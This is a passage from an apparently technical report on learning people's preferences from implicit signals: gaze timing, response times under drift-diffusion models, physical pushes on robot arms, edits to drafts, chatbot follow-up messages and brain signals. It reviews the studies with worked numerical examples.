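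The best-known attempt to exploit the timing of gaze is *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze* (Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues, 2015). Participants heard statements such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and saw two responses, one of which the computer had secretly picked as the target. Once a participant had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other response for at least 250, both disappeared and the participant had to choose. People chose the target 58% of the time in one experiment and 55% in another, without noticing that their gaze had set the timing.

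Those figures are biased because they leave out trials in which the person did not meet the viewing rule within three seconds. Someone who already prefers the other response may keep looking at it and never give the target its 750 milliseconds, so the remaining trials contain too many people who favored the target from the start. Falandays, Spevack and colleagues (2021) report in *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* that the 58% falls to 54% when the omitted trials are included.

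Newell and Le Pelley repeated the experiment in 2018 and found no effect on moral choices when they counted every trial. Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, suspected that the participants in that study had firmer opinions on the questions, so they selected questions that divided their own student population almost evenly and tested 56 people. Participants chose the target 63% of the time when timed-out trials were excluded. Including those trials removed most of the apparent effect, lowering the figure to 52.3%, and whether that differs from chance depends on the statistical test.

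If looking changes moral choices, it shifts them by perhaps two to four percentage points, and mainly when people are undecided. People are often similarly undecided between two good AI answers. Mouse movement can have a similar influence. When Falandays, Spevack and colleagues made a computer mouse move slightly more easily toward one of two responses, participants chose that response slightly more often.

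## Hesitation as a sign of how strong a preference is

When someone picks one of two AI answers, the time they take may indicate how strongly they prefer it, since people usually decide quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the two are close. Neither the pick itself nor the late shift of their eyes toward the chosen answer shows how strong the preference is.

The strength of a preference matters whenever a decision involves risk. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that can take a safe action with a mediocre result or a risky one that usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. Two people could rank these results in the same order and still want different actions. A person who only slightly prefers the good result to the mediocre one would probably want the safe action, while a person who strongly prefers it might accept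 the risk.

### Slow choices, pauses and halted movements

A slow choice is the easiest kind of hesitation to measure. Response time is the time between when two options appear and when the person picks one. A long response time may mean that the person is nearly indifferent, but the options may also be hard to compare, the person may be careful by nature, or something may have interrupted them.

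The response-time experiments below timed choices between two options, so they provide little evidence about pauses in typing or speech, where people aren't choosing from a fixed set. Someone who stops in the middle of a message to an assistant may be searching for a word, rethinking the request or wondering whether to share something private with a system they don't trust. With voice assistants, silence also marks the end of a request, so the assistant may start answering while the person is still thinking.

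A person may stop partway through a movement for several reasons. If a robot holds out a cup and the person's hand stops halfway, they may doubt that the robot will let go at the right moment, or they may be waiting for its arm to stop moving. They may also have noticed that the cup is hot, or no longer want it.

### How evidence builds up to a choice

Psychologists often explain response times with the drift-diffusion model. The previous section described a version of it that includes attention. The standard version has four steps:

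1. The person takes in the two options, for example by reading them. This is called non-decision time.
2. They start to compare the options, with the evidence at zero.
3. The evidence drifts toward the better option at an average rate r, the difference in value between the two. Random noise pushes it back and forth along the way.
4. When the evidence reaches a barrier, the person chooses. The barrier for the better option is at a, and the one for the worse option is at −a.

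A larger r means a stronger preference, which makes choices both faster and more consistent. A larger a means a more cautious person, who needs more evidence before choosing and is therefore slower but more consistent. The model gives exact formulas for both effects:

P(choose the better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ar))

mean decision time = a × tanh(ar) / r

The function tanh(x) is (e^x − e^−x) / (e^x + e^−x), which rises from 0 toward 1 as x grows. When r is 0, the mean time is a². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score difference of 2ar, so the model adds timing to a formula that reward models already use. Some values, in arbitrary units of time, are:

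| Difference in value (r) | Better option chosen, a = 1 | Mean time, a = 1 | Better option chosen, a = 2 | Mean time, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 | 88.1% | 3.05 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 98.2% | 1.93 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 99.97% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | over 99.99% | 0.67 |

With a = 1, people choose the better option 98.2% of the time when the difference is 2 and 99.8% of the time when it is 3. The rates are nearly the same, but the mean decision time falls by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop where customers skip almost every product. The skips all look the same, but a slow one may be a sign that the customer was tempted.

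A single response time is still weak evidence. In the model, individual times have a standard deviation of 0.32 when the difference is 2 and 0.19 when it is 3, and both are larger than the gap between the two means. By a rough calculation, an observer who knows *a* needs about 30 timed choices to tell these two differences apart with 95% reliability. Without the times, the observer needs about 400.

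Slow choices are more informative than fast ones. With a = 1, an indifferent person takes longer than 1 unit of time in 37% of choices, compared with 7% for someone whose options differ by 2. A choice that slow therefore favors indifference by a likelihood ratio of about 5. The indifferent person takes less than 0.3 units in 14% of choices, compared with 33% for the other person, so a choice that fast favors the stronger preference by a ratio of only about 2.5.

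### When caution looks like a weak preference

Using these ratios requires knowing how cautious the person is. A cautious person with a = 2 and a difference of 2 takes longer than 1 unit in 41% of choices, slightly more often than the indifferent person with a = 1. An observer who sees one slow choice and knows nothing else about the person can't tell a cautious person with a strong preference from a less cautious one with no preference.

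The same confound affects averages. Suppose the observer counts each choice of the better option as +1 and each choice of the worse one as −1. The average is then tanh(ar), and dividing it by the mean time gives a simple result:

average choice / mean time = r / a

A cautious person with a = 2 and r = 1 chooses the better option 98.2% of the time and takes 1.93 units of time on average. Their average choice is 0.964, and dividing this by their average time gives 0.5. An observer who assumes a = 1 therefore infers that r is 0.5, half the true value.

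Many repeated choices would reveal the mistake. If a were 1 and r were 0.5, the person would choose the better option only 73% of the time, and the mean time could never exceed 1. The observer could work out ar = 2 from the choice rate and r/a = 0.5 from the ratio, and so find the correct values, r = 1 and a = 2. But an annotator usually judges a given pair of AI answers only once, so there is no choice rate to check.

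Caution is less of a problem when the observer compares choices by the same person. Dividing all of that person's preferences by the same caution parameter *a* leaves their order unchanged, as Li, Zhang and colleagues point out. Problems arise when the observer compares different people, or when one person's *a* changes because they are tired or hurried.

Non-decision time, which includes reading time, is another confound, especially for text. It is roughly constant for pictures, but reading two 200-word answers at four words a second takes 100 seconds, and someone who reads 10% more slowly needs about ten seconds more. A whole decision in the experiments on money described next usually took only one to three seconds, so ordinary variation in reading speed could easily hide the part of the response time that depends on preference.

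### Response times from real people

*Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) analyzed experiments in which people decided whether to take a gamble, wait for a larger payment or share money with a stranger. In every dataset, people were slowest when their other choices implied that they were nearly indifferent. *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior* reports the same pattern in snack choices, where response times fell roughly linearly as the difference between people's ratings of the two snacks grew.

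Even a single response time can indicate how averse a person is to losses. In one of the gambling experiments, all 61 participants first decided whether to accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Among the 44 who declined, those who decided faster tended to be more averse to losses, as estimated from all 30 of their choices, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation was about as large for the 17 who accepted, but it could have been due to chance.

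People were also more likely to change their minds about slow choices. In another gambling experiment, participants faced each gamble twice. First decisions that they later reversed had taken a median of 2.36 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for those they repeated. The gap was smaller in the experiment on waiting for money (1.36 seconds against 1.17). Slower choices were still more likely to be reversed after Konovalov and Krajbich accounted for how close the options were in value.

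Even slow choices usually reflected what the person wanted. In the gambling experiment, 80% of the slower half of choices matched the person's estimated preferences, compared with 89% of the faster half. Being in the slower half therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 as evidence that a choice goes against the person's usual preference. This is weaker evidence than the long look in the shop.

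Response times can even replace choices as data for estimating preferences. *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times* reports that estimates of people's patience based only on response times were nearly identical to estimates based on their choices. Konovalov and Krajbich had more mixed results. Their best method used only the slowest tenth of each person's decisions and assumed the person was close to indifferent in those. Across four measures of preference, its estimates correlated with the choice-based estimates at 0.44 to 0.71. This simple method did better than fitting the drift-diffusion model to all the response times with the same barrier for everyone, which gave correlations of 0.36 to 0.57.

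All these decisions were quick, repetitive and easy to describe in numbers. Comparing two AI answers about a tenancy dispute is slower and more complex, and people may reason their way to a conclusion instead of waiting for a feeling to build up. Konovalov and Krajbich acknowledge that a long response time in such decisions may reflect careful thought. Observers could disagree about whether it means the person is well informed or has no idea.

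### Training on choices and times

Most tests of response times in preference learning have used simulated times. Li, Zhang and colleagues built a system that tries to find a person's favorite option within a limited time by asking them to compare pairs. For each pair, it divides the average choice by the mean decision time, then uses the results to estimate how much the person values each feature of the options. To test the system, the researchers estimated the parameters r and a for each participant in three datasets of real choices and times, then simulated new choices and times from those values. Using the times reduced errors in all three datasets.

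The simulated participants followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so these tests show that the method works if the model is correct. Response times helped most when preferences were strong. They added little for near-ties, because people's choices between close options vary from one occasion to the next, and that variation already shows that the options are close. A system could avoid using response times by asking only about near-ties, but people take longest to answer those questions.

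Datasets for training AI assistants rarely contain repeated judgments of the same pair, so a developer can't calculate a mean time for each one. A second model has to predict it, and its errors affect the inferred preferences. If a = 1, the simplest approach is to choose r to minimize

(choice − r × t)²

averaged over the data. Here choice is +1 or −1 and t is the predicted mean time for the comparison. If t is 10% too long, r comes out 9% too small, because the training keeps the product of the two the same.

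Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss (the quantity that training minimizes) that is less sensitive to such errors:

(choice − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

T is the time the person actually took, and r₀ is a rough first estimate of r, which can come from the choices alone. The added term corrects for the difference between the actual and predicted times. Suppose the true r is 2, the predicted time is 10% too long and r₀ is 1.6. The simple loss gives an r of 1.82, and the corrected one gives 1.96. The remaining error is about 2%, the product of the 9% error from the predicted time and the 20% error in r₀. The error disappears if either the predicted time or r₀ is right.

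In tests by Sawarni and colleagues, the corrected loss gave more accurate results than the simple loss or standard training on choices. One test used AI-generated images from a public dataset, but a scoring model rated the images, and the researchers simulated both the choices and the response times. They also assumed that everyone shares the same preferences.

### Comparing times within one person

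ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, sorts comparisons by response time only within groups where the times are comparable, such as one annotator's judgments. It then trains the reward model to predict larger score differences for the faster judgments. Only the order of the times matters, so someone who takes twice as long over everything produces the same ranking, and the method doesn't require knowing how cautious each person is.

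For example, an annotator makes three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. The method ranks them in that order and adds a fourth item at the bottom with a fixed score of 0. Each item's score, s, is the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. The probability that an item comes next in the ranking is

e^s / sum of e^s for all items not yet ranked

If the three differences, from the fastest choice to the slowest, are 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, the observed ranking has a probability of about 16%. If the differences are reversed, so that the slowest choice has the largest one, the probability falls to 4%. Training raises the probability of the observed ranking, which pushes the reward model toward larger differences for faster choices. The item with a score of 0 keeps the differences positive, so the reward model still favors the answers the annotator chose.

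In simulations with artificial annotators who worked at different speeds, ResponseRank matched a standard reward model with 61–83% of the data. Pooling the annotators into one group removed most of the advantage.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tried real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI answers. They ranked times only within one annotator and among texts of similar length, but the times did not improve the reward model. The recorded times included explaining each choice and rating the answers on several qualities, so times from a simpler task might be more informative. This is still the most relevant test, because it used real response times from people judging AI answers.

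Agreement between annotators worked better. Four people had judged each pair in MultiPref, and ranking the pairs by how much the annotators agreed raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. Using the annotators' statements about whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

### Learning from people who differ

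A reward model trained on many people's choices can favor an answer that is worse for them on average. Suppose three-quarters of annotators slightly prefer answer A, by 0.5, and the other quarter strongly prefer B, by 3. With a = 1, A gets 55% of the choices, so a standard reward model scores it higher, even though the average preference favors B by 0.375. Response times reflect this imbalance, averaging 0.92 for choices of A and 0.60 for choices of B.

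Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to estimate annotators' average preference, giving more weight to faster choices. When the parameter a is 1, a choice made in 0.3 units of time counts about 15 times as much as one made in 1 unit. They prove that with enough data the estimate approaches the true average, even if each annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice.

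The proof assumes that all annotators have the same barrier, whose height the method can estimate from the data. If caution varies, hasty annotators count for more than careful ones with the same preferences. Anyone who learns about the weighting could also gain influence by clicking quickly. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may differ between annotators and over time.

The method was tested on simulated data and then on real choices and response times from 98 people who chose between a small payment now and $10 later. With 5,000 choices, it scored 0.998 using response times and about 0.994 without them, on a measure where 1 means a perfect match with the direction of the average preference. The improvement is real but tiny because the choices alone were already almost enough.

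Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study how a model can adapt to a new person from a few examples without retraining. They gave a small language model, GPT-2, some of a person's earlier choices and had it predict the next one. The data came from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods and would receive one food at random from the pair they chose. For people who were not in the training data, with 16 examples each, the model predicted 70.5% of choices correctly when it had the response times and 63.1% when it didn't. With four examples, the figures were 60.5% and 58.1%.

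These are real response times, and the gain with 16 examples is substantial, but the model also had each person's ratings of the foods. A chat assistant would not have such ratings for its own answers. In the study's simulations, response times improved predictions for people unlike those in the training data but made them slightly worse for similar people. Response times may therefore be most useful when a system knows little about the person.

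All of these methods except ResponseRank assume some form of the drift-diffusion model. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) proves a more general result. Noise in people's choices can make them pick the less valued option most of the time. The paper gives a condition on response times that rules this out without assuming any particular kind of noise.

### Attention during the decision

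Response times also depend on where people look while they decide. In 2010, Krajbich and colleagues had participants rate 70 snacks and then choose between pairs of them. *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* recounts that they more often chose the snack they had looked at longer, even when they had rated both equally. The researchers explained this with the attention-weighted model from the previous section.

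The pattern reverses for things people dislike. According to *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, people are less likely to choose an unpleasant item the longer they look at it. Attention also affects judgments that don't involve taste. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) found in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* that directing people's attention to one option biased simple visual judgments, as the model predicts.

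If attention works this way, speed depends on how good the options are as well as on how much they differ. Suppose the option a person isn't looking at counts for half its value. If both options are worth 0.8, the evidence moves toward the one they are looking at by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 per unit of time. If both are worth 0.2, it moves by only 0.1. The person will therefore tend to choose faster between two excellent answers than between two poor ones, although they have no preference in either case. A system that treats speed as a sign of a strong preference would wrongly infer one between the excellent answers. Developers could check for this by comparing response times for pairs of equally good answers with those for pairs of equally bad ones.

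### Hesitation in movement

People working next to a robot often pause because of the robot. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026) uses a camera to track an assembly worker's hands and calculates

hesitation = time with slow hands / time working with the robot

The calculation leaves out time when the worker isn't working with the robot or has finished the task. The system treats the score as a sign of mental workload rather than of what the worker wants. If a worker's hands are nearly still for 6 of 20 seconds, the score is 0.3. But waiting for the robot counts as hesitation, so if the worker spent 4 of those 6 seconds waiting for the arm, a faster robot could lower the score without the worker finding the task any easier.

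Hesitant movement can also communicate something to other people. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026) lists several reasons why people hesitate around others, including working out who goes first, showing uncertainty and softening a commitment. When two people reach for the same object, for example, one may slow down to let the other take it. Moon and colleagues recorded such moments, identified a typical pattern of acceleration and had a robot reproduce it to test whether people could distinguish it from an abrupt stop. A robot might also use this pattern to recognize when a person is giving way. The gesture is partly deliberate, so it is less clearly an implicit signal than a slow click.

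*Timely Negotiation and Correction of Shared Intentions With Body Motion* (2019) describes a robot arm that can offer an object to a person's left or right hand. If the person holds out both hands, the robot treats either as acceptable and chooses quickly. If they turn or walk away, it stops reaching toward them. If they hold out neither hand, it assumes they are expressing no preference between the two. That assumption is reasonable when the person is certain to take the object, but someone who distrusts the robot or doesn't want the object may also keep both hands at their sides.

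### When to ask about a hesitation

If someone hesitates because two options are nearly equal, asking which they prefer may not be worthwhile, because they lose very little from a wrong guess. Suppose the options differ in value by 0.1 and asking a question subtracts 0.2, as it did for the robot choosing between two cups. Asking then isn't worthwhile even if the answer is certain to be right, and it wouldn't be certain, because a nearly indifferent person answers almost at random.

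A question is more useful when the hesitation might mean that something is wrong. Suppose a robot is handing someone a cup of hot tea, and the person's fingers stop just as they touch it. There is a 95% chance that the person is adjusting their grip and a 5% chance that they don't have hold of the cup. If the harm from a spill is 10, the expected harm from letting go is 0.5, so the robot should keep hold and ask. If the object is a paper napkin and the harm from dropping it is 0.5, the expected harm is 0.025, so the robot should let go.

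People reverse slow choices more often than fast ones, so when a user hesitates for a long time before approving an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email or permanently deleting files, an assistant has reason to check with them. If the user can easily undo the action, the assistant can go ahead. A slow choice is only modest evidence of a mistake, so an assistant that asked after every delay would mostly interrupt people who meant what they chose.

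What the system asks also matters. "Are you sure?" makes the person repeat a decision they already found difficult. "Would it help to see how these two differ?" is better if the options are hard to compare, and "Is something wrong with the cup?" gives a person who distrusts the robot a chance to say so.

A pause in the middle of typing or speaking usually doesn't call for a question or an inference. The person hasn't finished, and an interruption could make them lose their train of thought. Waiting a few more seconds does little harm, and the rest of the sentence will often explain the pause.

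## Corrections, edits and other reactions to a mistake

A correction often shows what a person would prefer, which hesitation rarely does even when it suggests that something is wrong. Someone who pushes a robot arm down while it carries their mug shows that they dislike its path and want the mug lower. Pushing takes effort, so people who don't mind the path seldom do it, whereas almost anyone might glance at a moving arm.

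A correction is an implicit signal if the person only wants to fix the current task, and closer to explicit feedback if they mean to teach the robot. In most of the robot experiments below, the researchers asked participants to correct the robot, so the results measure how well robots learn from corrections but not how often people would make them at home.

### From a push to a preference

Robots traditionally treat a person's push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, instead treated the push as evidence that the robot had the wrong goal.

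Their robot describes each path by a few features, such as how close the mug stays to the table. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and follows the path with the highest score. The designers supply the features, but some of the weights are wrong at first. When someone pushes the arm, the software does the following:

1. It bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, and assumes that the person wants the bent path.
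2. It adds up each feature along the planned path and along the bent one.
3. It shifts each weight according to the difference.
4. It plans the best path under the new weights and follows that for the rest of the task.

The rule for the third step is

new weight = old weight + α × (feature on bent path − feature on planned path)

where α sets the size of the shift. The rule comes from the noisily rational model of choice. If the bent path has d more of some feature, the software looks for the weight w that maximizes

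w × d − (w − old weight)² / 2α

The first term is larger when the bent path scores better than the planned one, and the second penalizes large changes to the weight. The maximum is at w = old weight + αd. The term for the person's effort drops out, because the model assumes it is the same whatever the person wants. A harder push still has more influence, since it bends the path farther.

Suppose a robot cares about keeping a mug upright (weight 1) but not about keeping it near the table (weight 0). Both features run from 0 to 1, and α is 1. The planned path scores 0.3 for closeness to the table and 0.9 for uprightness. A woman pushes the arm down, which raises closeness to 0.7, but her push also twists the gripper a little and lowers uprightness to 0.7. The new weights are

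closeness: 0 + (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.4

uprightness: 1 + (0.7 − 0.9) = 0.8

| Path | Closeness | Uprightness | Score before the push | Score after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Bent by the push | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Low and upright | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The robot now chooses a path that is both low and upright, although nobody showed it one. Because it has learned a weight instead of a path, it can also apply what it learned elsewhere. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give the example of a robot that stays closer to a second table after a person has pushed it toward the first. They also simulated a person who wanted a robot to keep coffee away from a laptop. The robot needed four corrections before it avoided the laptop by itself, fewer than a robot that only bent its path after each push.

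Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people, who corrected a robot arm as it carried a cup at the wrong angle, too high above a table or over a laptop. They pushed less hard and for less time when the robot learned from their corrections than when it sprang back to its original path. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted, against 1.7 for the robot that didn't learn. They did not find the learning robot more predictable (4.7 against 4.9), and one participant thought that a hard push sometimes made it "fall into another mode".

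Some of this advantage was built into the comparison, since the other robot could not learn at all. The researchers also chose the goals and showed participants the right path beforehand. The robot had only one weight to correct in each task, so it never had to infer which aspect of its behavior a person objected to.

### Changes the person did not intend

In the mug example, the weight on uprightness fell from 1 to 0.8 even though the woman didn't want to tilt the mug. After three such pushes the weight would be 0.4, and the robot might start tilting the mug to take a shorter path, so she would have to correct a fault that her earlier corrections had caused.

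In 2018 the same research group proposed that the robot update only one weight per push, the weight on the feature that changed most. In the example, closeness changed by 0.4 and uprightness by 0.2, so the robot updates only the weight on closeness. The person can still correct something else with a later push.

Losey and colleagues simulated a clumsy person who tended to pull the robot's arm toward their body while pushing it down. That person had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight at once and 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. For a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two methods worked equally well.

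The results with real people were less clear. Twelve participants corrected a robot that carried a cup too high in one task, and both too high and at the wrong angle in another. In both tasks, updating one feature at a time led to fewer shifts in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo their own corrections. When both features were wrong, this method also produced more accurate final weights, but when only the height was wrong, the robot learned the height less accurately than when it updated every feature at once. Time and force did not differ significantly in either task.

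This is surprising, because a single fault seems ideal for a rule that assumes people correct one thing at a time. It may be because the feature that changes most isn't always the one the person cares about. If the woman's push had lowered the mug by 0.4 but tilted it by 0.5, the robot would have learned only about the tilt. The participants also knew which method the robot was using and how it worked, so they may have adapted their pushes to it.

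### Objections the robot cannot represent

People may also care about something the robot's features don't include. Suppose a woman pushes a robot's arm away because it comes too close to her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. If her push also lowers the arm, the robot concludes that she wants it nearer the table. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* by checking whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change the robot detected. Someone who wants the arm lower will mostly push down, so a mostly sideways push probably has another purpose.

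Their measure of efficiency is an estimate of the rationality coefficient β:

β = k / (2 × (size of the actual push² − size of the smallest sufficient push²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and the smallest sufficient push is the gentlest one that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. Suppose k is 2 and the woman could have lowered the arm just as far by pushing only 3 units down. If she pushes 3 units down and 1 sideways, the squared size of her push is 10, and β is 2 / (2 × (10 − 9)) = 1. If she pushes 3 down and 4 sideways, the squared size is 25, and β is about 0.06. The robot compares β with values from earlier recorded pushes to estimate the probability that the push concerned something it represents. The lower this probability, the less the robot changes its weights.

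The researchers collected those recordings by asking 12 people to correct one feature of a moving arm. Estimates of β were higher when the robot's model included that feature. When the model lacked it, the pushes still changed other features enough to mislead a robot that trusted every correction. In a second experiment with 12 people, the cautious robot performed better than the trusting one when the correction involved a feature missing from the model, and about equally well otherwise.

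The cautious robot avoids learning the wrong thing, but it doesn't learn what the woman wanted, so she would have to push it away again on the next task. It might also ignore corrections it could have understood from people who can't push efficiently. Someone with a tremor, for example, might aim straight down and still produce a low β. The second experiment provides little evidence about this risk because its participants were 18 to 30 years old.

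Adding features doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out that a robot with a richer model can more easily find a wrong explanation that fits a push fairly well, and attribute the mismatch to the person's clumsiness. The robot may need many varied corrections to detect that none of its explanations fits them all.

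### Explaining a push in words

A person can clear up much of this ambiguity by speaking. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combined corrections with remarks such as "Stay far from the cones!", which are explicit feedback, to interpret what the person did. A language model receives the remark, a description of the scene and the changes in the features. It then estimates which features the remark is about, how much each weight should change and how certain that is. The change in each weight is

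(σ² × change in feature + μ) / (Λ × σ² + 1)

where μ is the change that the language model proposes and σ² is its uncertainty. Λ sets how firmly the weight stays in place, and is low for features that the remark concerns and high for the rest.

Suppose a driver steers a semi-autonomous car away from a traffic cone, which raises the feature for distance from cones by 0.4 but lowers the feature for staying in lane by 0.2. The language model proposes raising the weight on cones by 1, and Λ for cones is 1. If the driver mentions cones, σ² might be 0.1, and the weight rises by 0.95, close to the proposal. If the driver only says "careful", σ² might be 10, and the weight rises by 0.45, close to the 0.4 change in the feature. The model proposes no change to the weight on staying in lane, and Λ for that feature is 100, so the weight barely changes in either case, whereas a robot that used the steering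 alone would have lowered it.

In a simulated drive past a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.08 with QuickLAP and 0.59 with steering corrections alone. In a simulated robot task, the errors were 0.044 and 0.102, a 56% reduction, so the reduction of "over 70%" in the paper's abstract doesn't apply to every test. Using only the language model's proposals worked about as well as QuickLAP in these simulations, but the model had already received information about the physical correction.

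Combining the two signals mattered more with real people. Fifteen non-experts taught a simulated car using a steering wheel and speech. The error was lower with both signals than with either the wheel or the language model's proposals alone. Participants often said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond directly to the car's features, so their steering supplied information that their words did not. One person said "stay away" while steering toward the obstacle. Abi Nader and colleagues report that the system avoided a harmful update in that case, but they did not test contradictory signals systematically.

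Participants did not find it significantly easier to speak and steer together than to steer alone. The system also took about 3 to 6 seconds to record, transcribe and interpret a remark, which is too long if a cup is already spilling. The researchers expect faster models to reduce this to less than a second.

### Edits to a draft

When a user edits an AI-written text, a system can also compare the two versions and look for a preference that explains the difference. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIPHER, a method that infers the preferences behind a user's edits and uses them when writing later responses. CIPHER outperformed the alternatives on two writing tasks, but GPT-4 simulated the user. A simulated user can edit every draft according to a fixed set of preferences, whereas a person may miss a problem,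 run out of time or want a different tone the next day. The researchers left tests with real people to future work.

The woman who wrote to her landlord changed two sentences. Suppose she replaced "I demand that you repair the boiler" with "Please repair the boiler", and added the date it broke. The first change suggests that she wants a politer letter, though perhaps only to this landlord, whose goodwill she needs. The second supplied a fact the assistant didn't have, so it is weak evidence of her taste. A system that applied the robot's update rule to the length of the text might conclude from the added date that she likes longer letters, even though the extra length, like the tilt of the mug, was unintended.

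The amount of editing is also a poor measure of a draft's quality. People may spend ten minutes polishing a good draft but discard a bad one at once. If a developer scores drafts by how many words users change and counts only the drafts they keep, the data will exclude the worst drafts. Counting every discarded draft as completely rewritten would penalize drafts that users discarded only because they no longer needed them.

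Undo is simpler to interpret in that the options are usually clear, since the person has seen the text before and after a change and goes back to the earlier version. But an undo doesn't show what change the person would prefer, and it often reverses several changes at once. Someone may undo a rewritten paragraph because of one wrong name even though they liked everything else. People also undo a change to compare the two versions, then restore it a few seconds later. A system that waited to see which version they kept would avoid counting that as a rejection.

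Many coding assistants suggest the next lines while a programmer types, and the programmer can accept them with one key. Accepting takes so little effort that people can do it just to read the suggestion properly or to get a starting point. A programmer who keeps typing may have rejected the suggestion or never read it.

Whether the code survives should therefore be more informative than whether the programmer accepted it. Suppose programmers accept 80% of good suggestions and 30% of bad ones. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 as evidence of a good suggestion. If, within an hour, they delete 10% of the good code they accepted and 70% of the bad, then 72% of good suggestions and 9% of bad ones survive, which gives survival a likelihood ratio of 8. Survival is also imperfect evidence, because programmers delete good code when their plans change and keep bad code when they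 don't notice the fault.

### Complaints and new wishes in conversation

People who talk to a chatbot can correct it by writing another message. Following an earlier classification, Liu and colleagues divide negative reactions into four types:

- rephrasing the request in the hope of a better answer
- pointing out that the answer is wrong
- pointing out the error and how to fix it
- asking for information that was missing

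Liu and colleagues call all of these implicit feedback. As this report uses the term, rephrasing is the clearest implicit signal, because the person is only trying to get an answer. Telling the chatbot that it is wrong is closer to explicit feedback.

Such reactions are common in long conversations. The researchers labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, and more than half contained feedback, most of it negative. GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the messages that people had labeled as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Newer models may do better, but the task is also hard for people. When two of the researchers labeled the same conversations, their Cohen's kappa for the exact type of feedback was 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

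The training experiment shows why using such messages is risky. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose first answer had drawn a negative reaction, using either the request alone or the request and the user's reaction. They then trained two smaller models on the new answers. Using reactions from everyday conversations raised the score of one model, Mistral-7B, from 5.8 to 6.3 on a benchmark of short questions, but lowered it from 52 to 32 on a benchmark of longer, more detailed requests. Training on answers to randomly selected requests, written without reactions, gave the best result on the second benchmark (56).

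Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the longer requests already stated clearly what the user wanted. Training a model to guess at unspoken wishes could make it follow such instructions less closely.

A follow-up can also be a new request. Suppose someone reads a summary they asked for and then writes "now in French". The first answer may have been exactly right. If a developer treats the message as a correction and trains the model to answer the original request in French, the model may give French summaries to people who want English ones. A request to label the vertical axis of a chart is harder to interpret. The chart may have been incomplete, or seeing it may have given the person an idea. The developer has to judge whether the assistant could reasonably have known from the first message what the person wanted.

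A comparison by Liu and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. A reward model compared answers written using the user's reaction with answers written from the request alone. It rated the answers that used the reaction higher in only 19% of cases when it was given just the original request, and in 48% when it was also given the reaction. Using the reaction often made an answer worse as a response to the original request, and gave it no advantage even when the reaction was taken into account.

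Praise is confounded in a different way, because some users praised a chatbot for helping with something it should have refused. Requests that led to positive reactions were also slightly more toxic than average. Training a model to produce more answers that people praise could therefore make it more willing to give harmful help.

### Reactions people cannot help

Some reactions to a mistake are involuntary. A person may wince when a robot nearly knocks over a glass, and a camera could record this without interrupting them. But people also frown when they concentrate or when the sun is in their eyes, and some hardly change their expression when something goes wrong. Even a clear wince doesn't show whether the robot should have gone slower, taken another path or left the glass alone.

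Brain activity changes too. When people see an error, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response called an error-related potential. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used this signal to train a robot arm to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting the objects around it. A classifier examined two-second recordings of brain activity and estimated the probability that the person had seen an error. The robot's reward was

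1 − probability of an error

combined with rewards and penalties for events such as completing the task or hitting an obstacle. For most of the 12 people whose recordings they used, the classifier was right 70–90% of the time, but for some it was only slightly better than chance.

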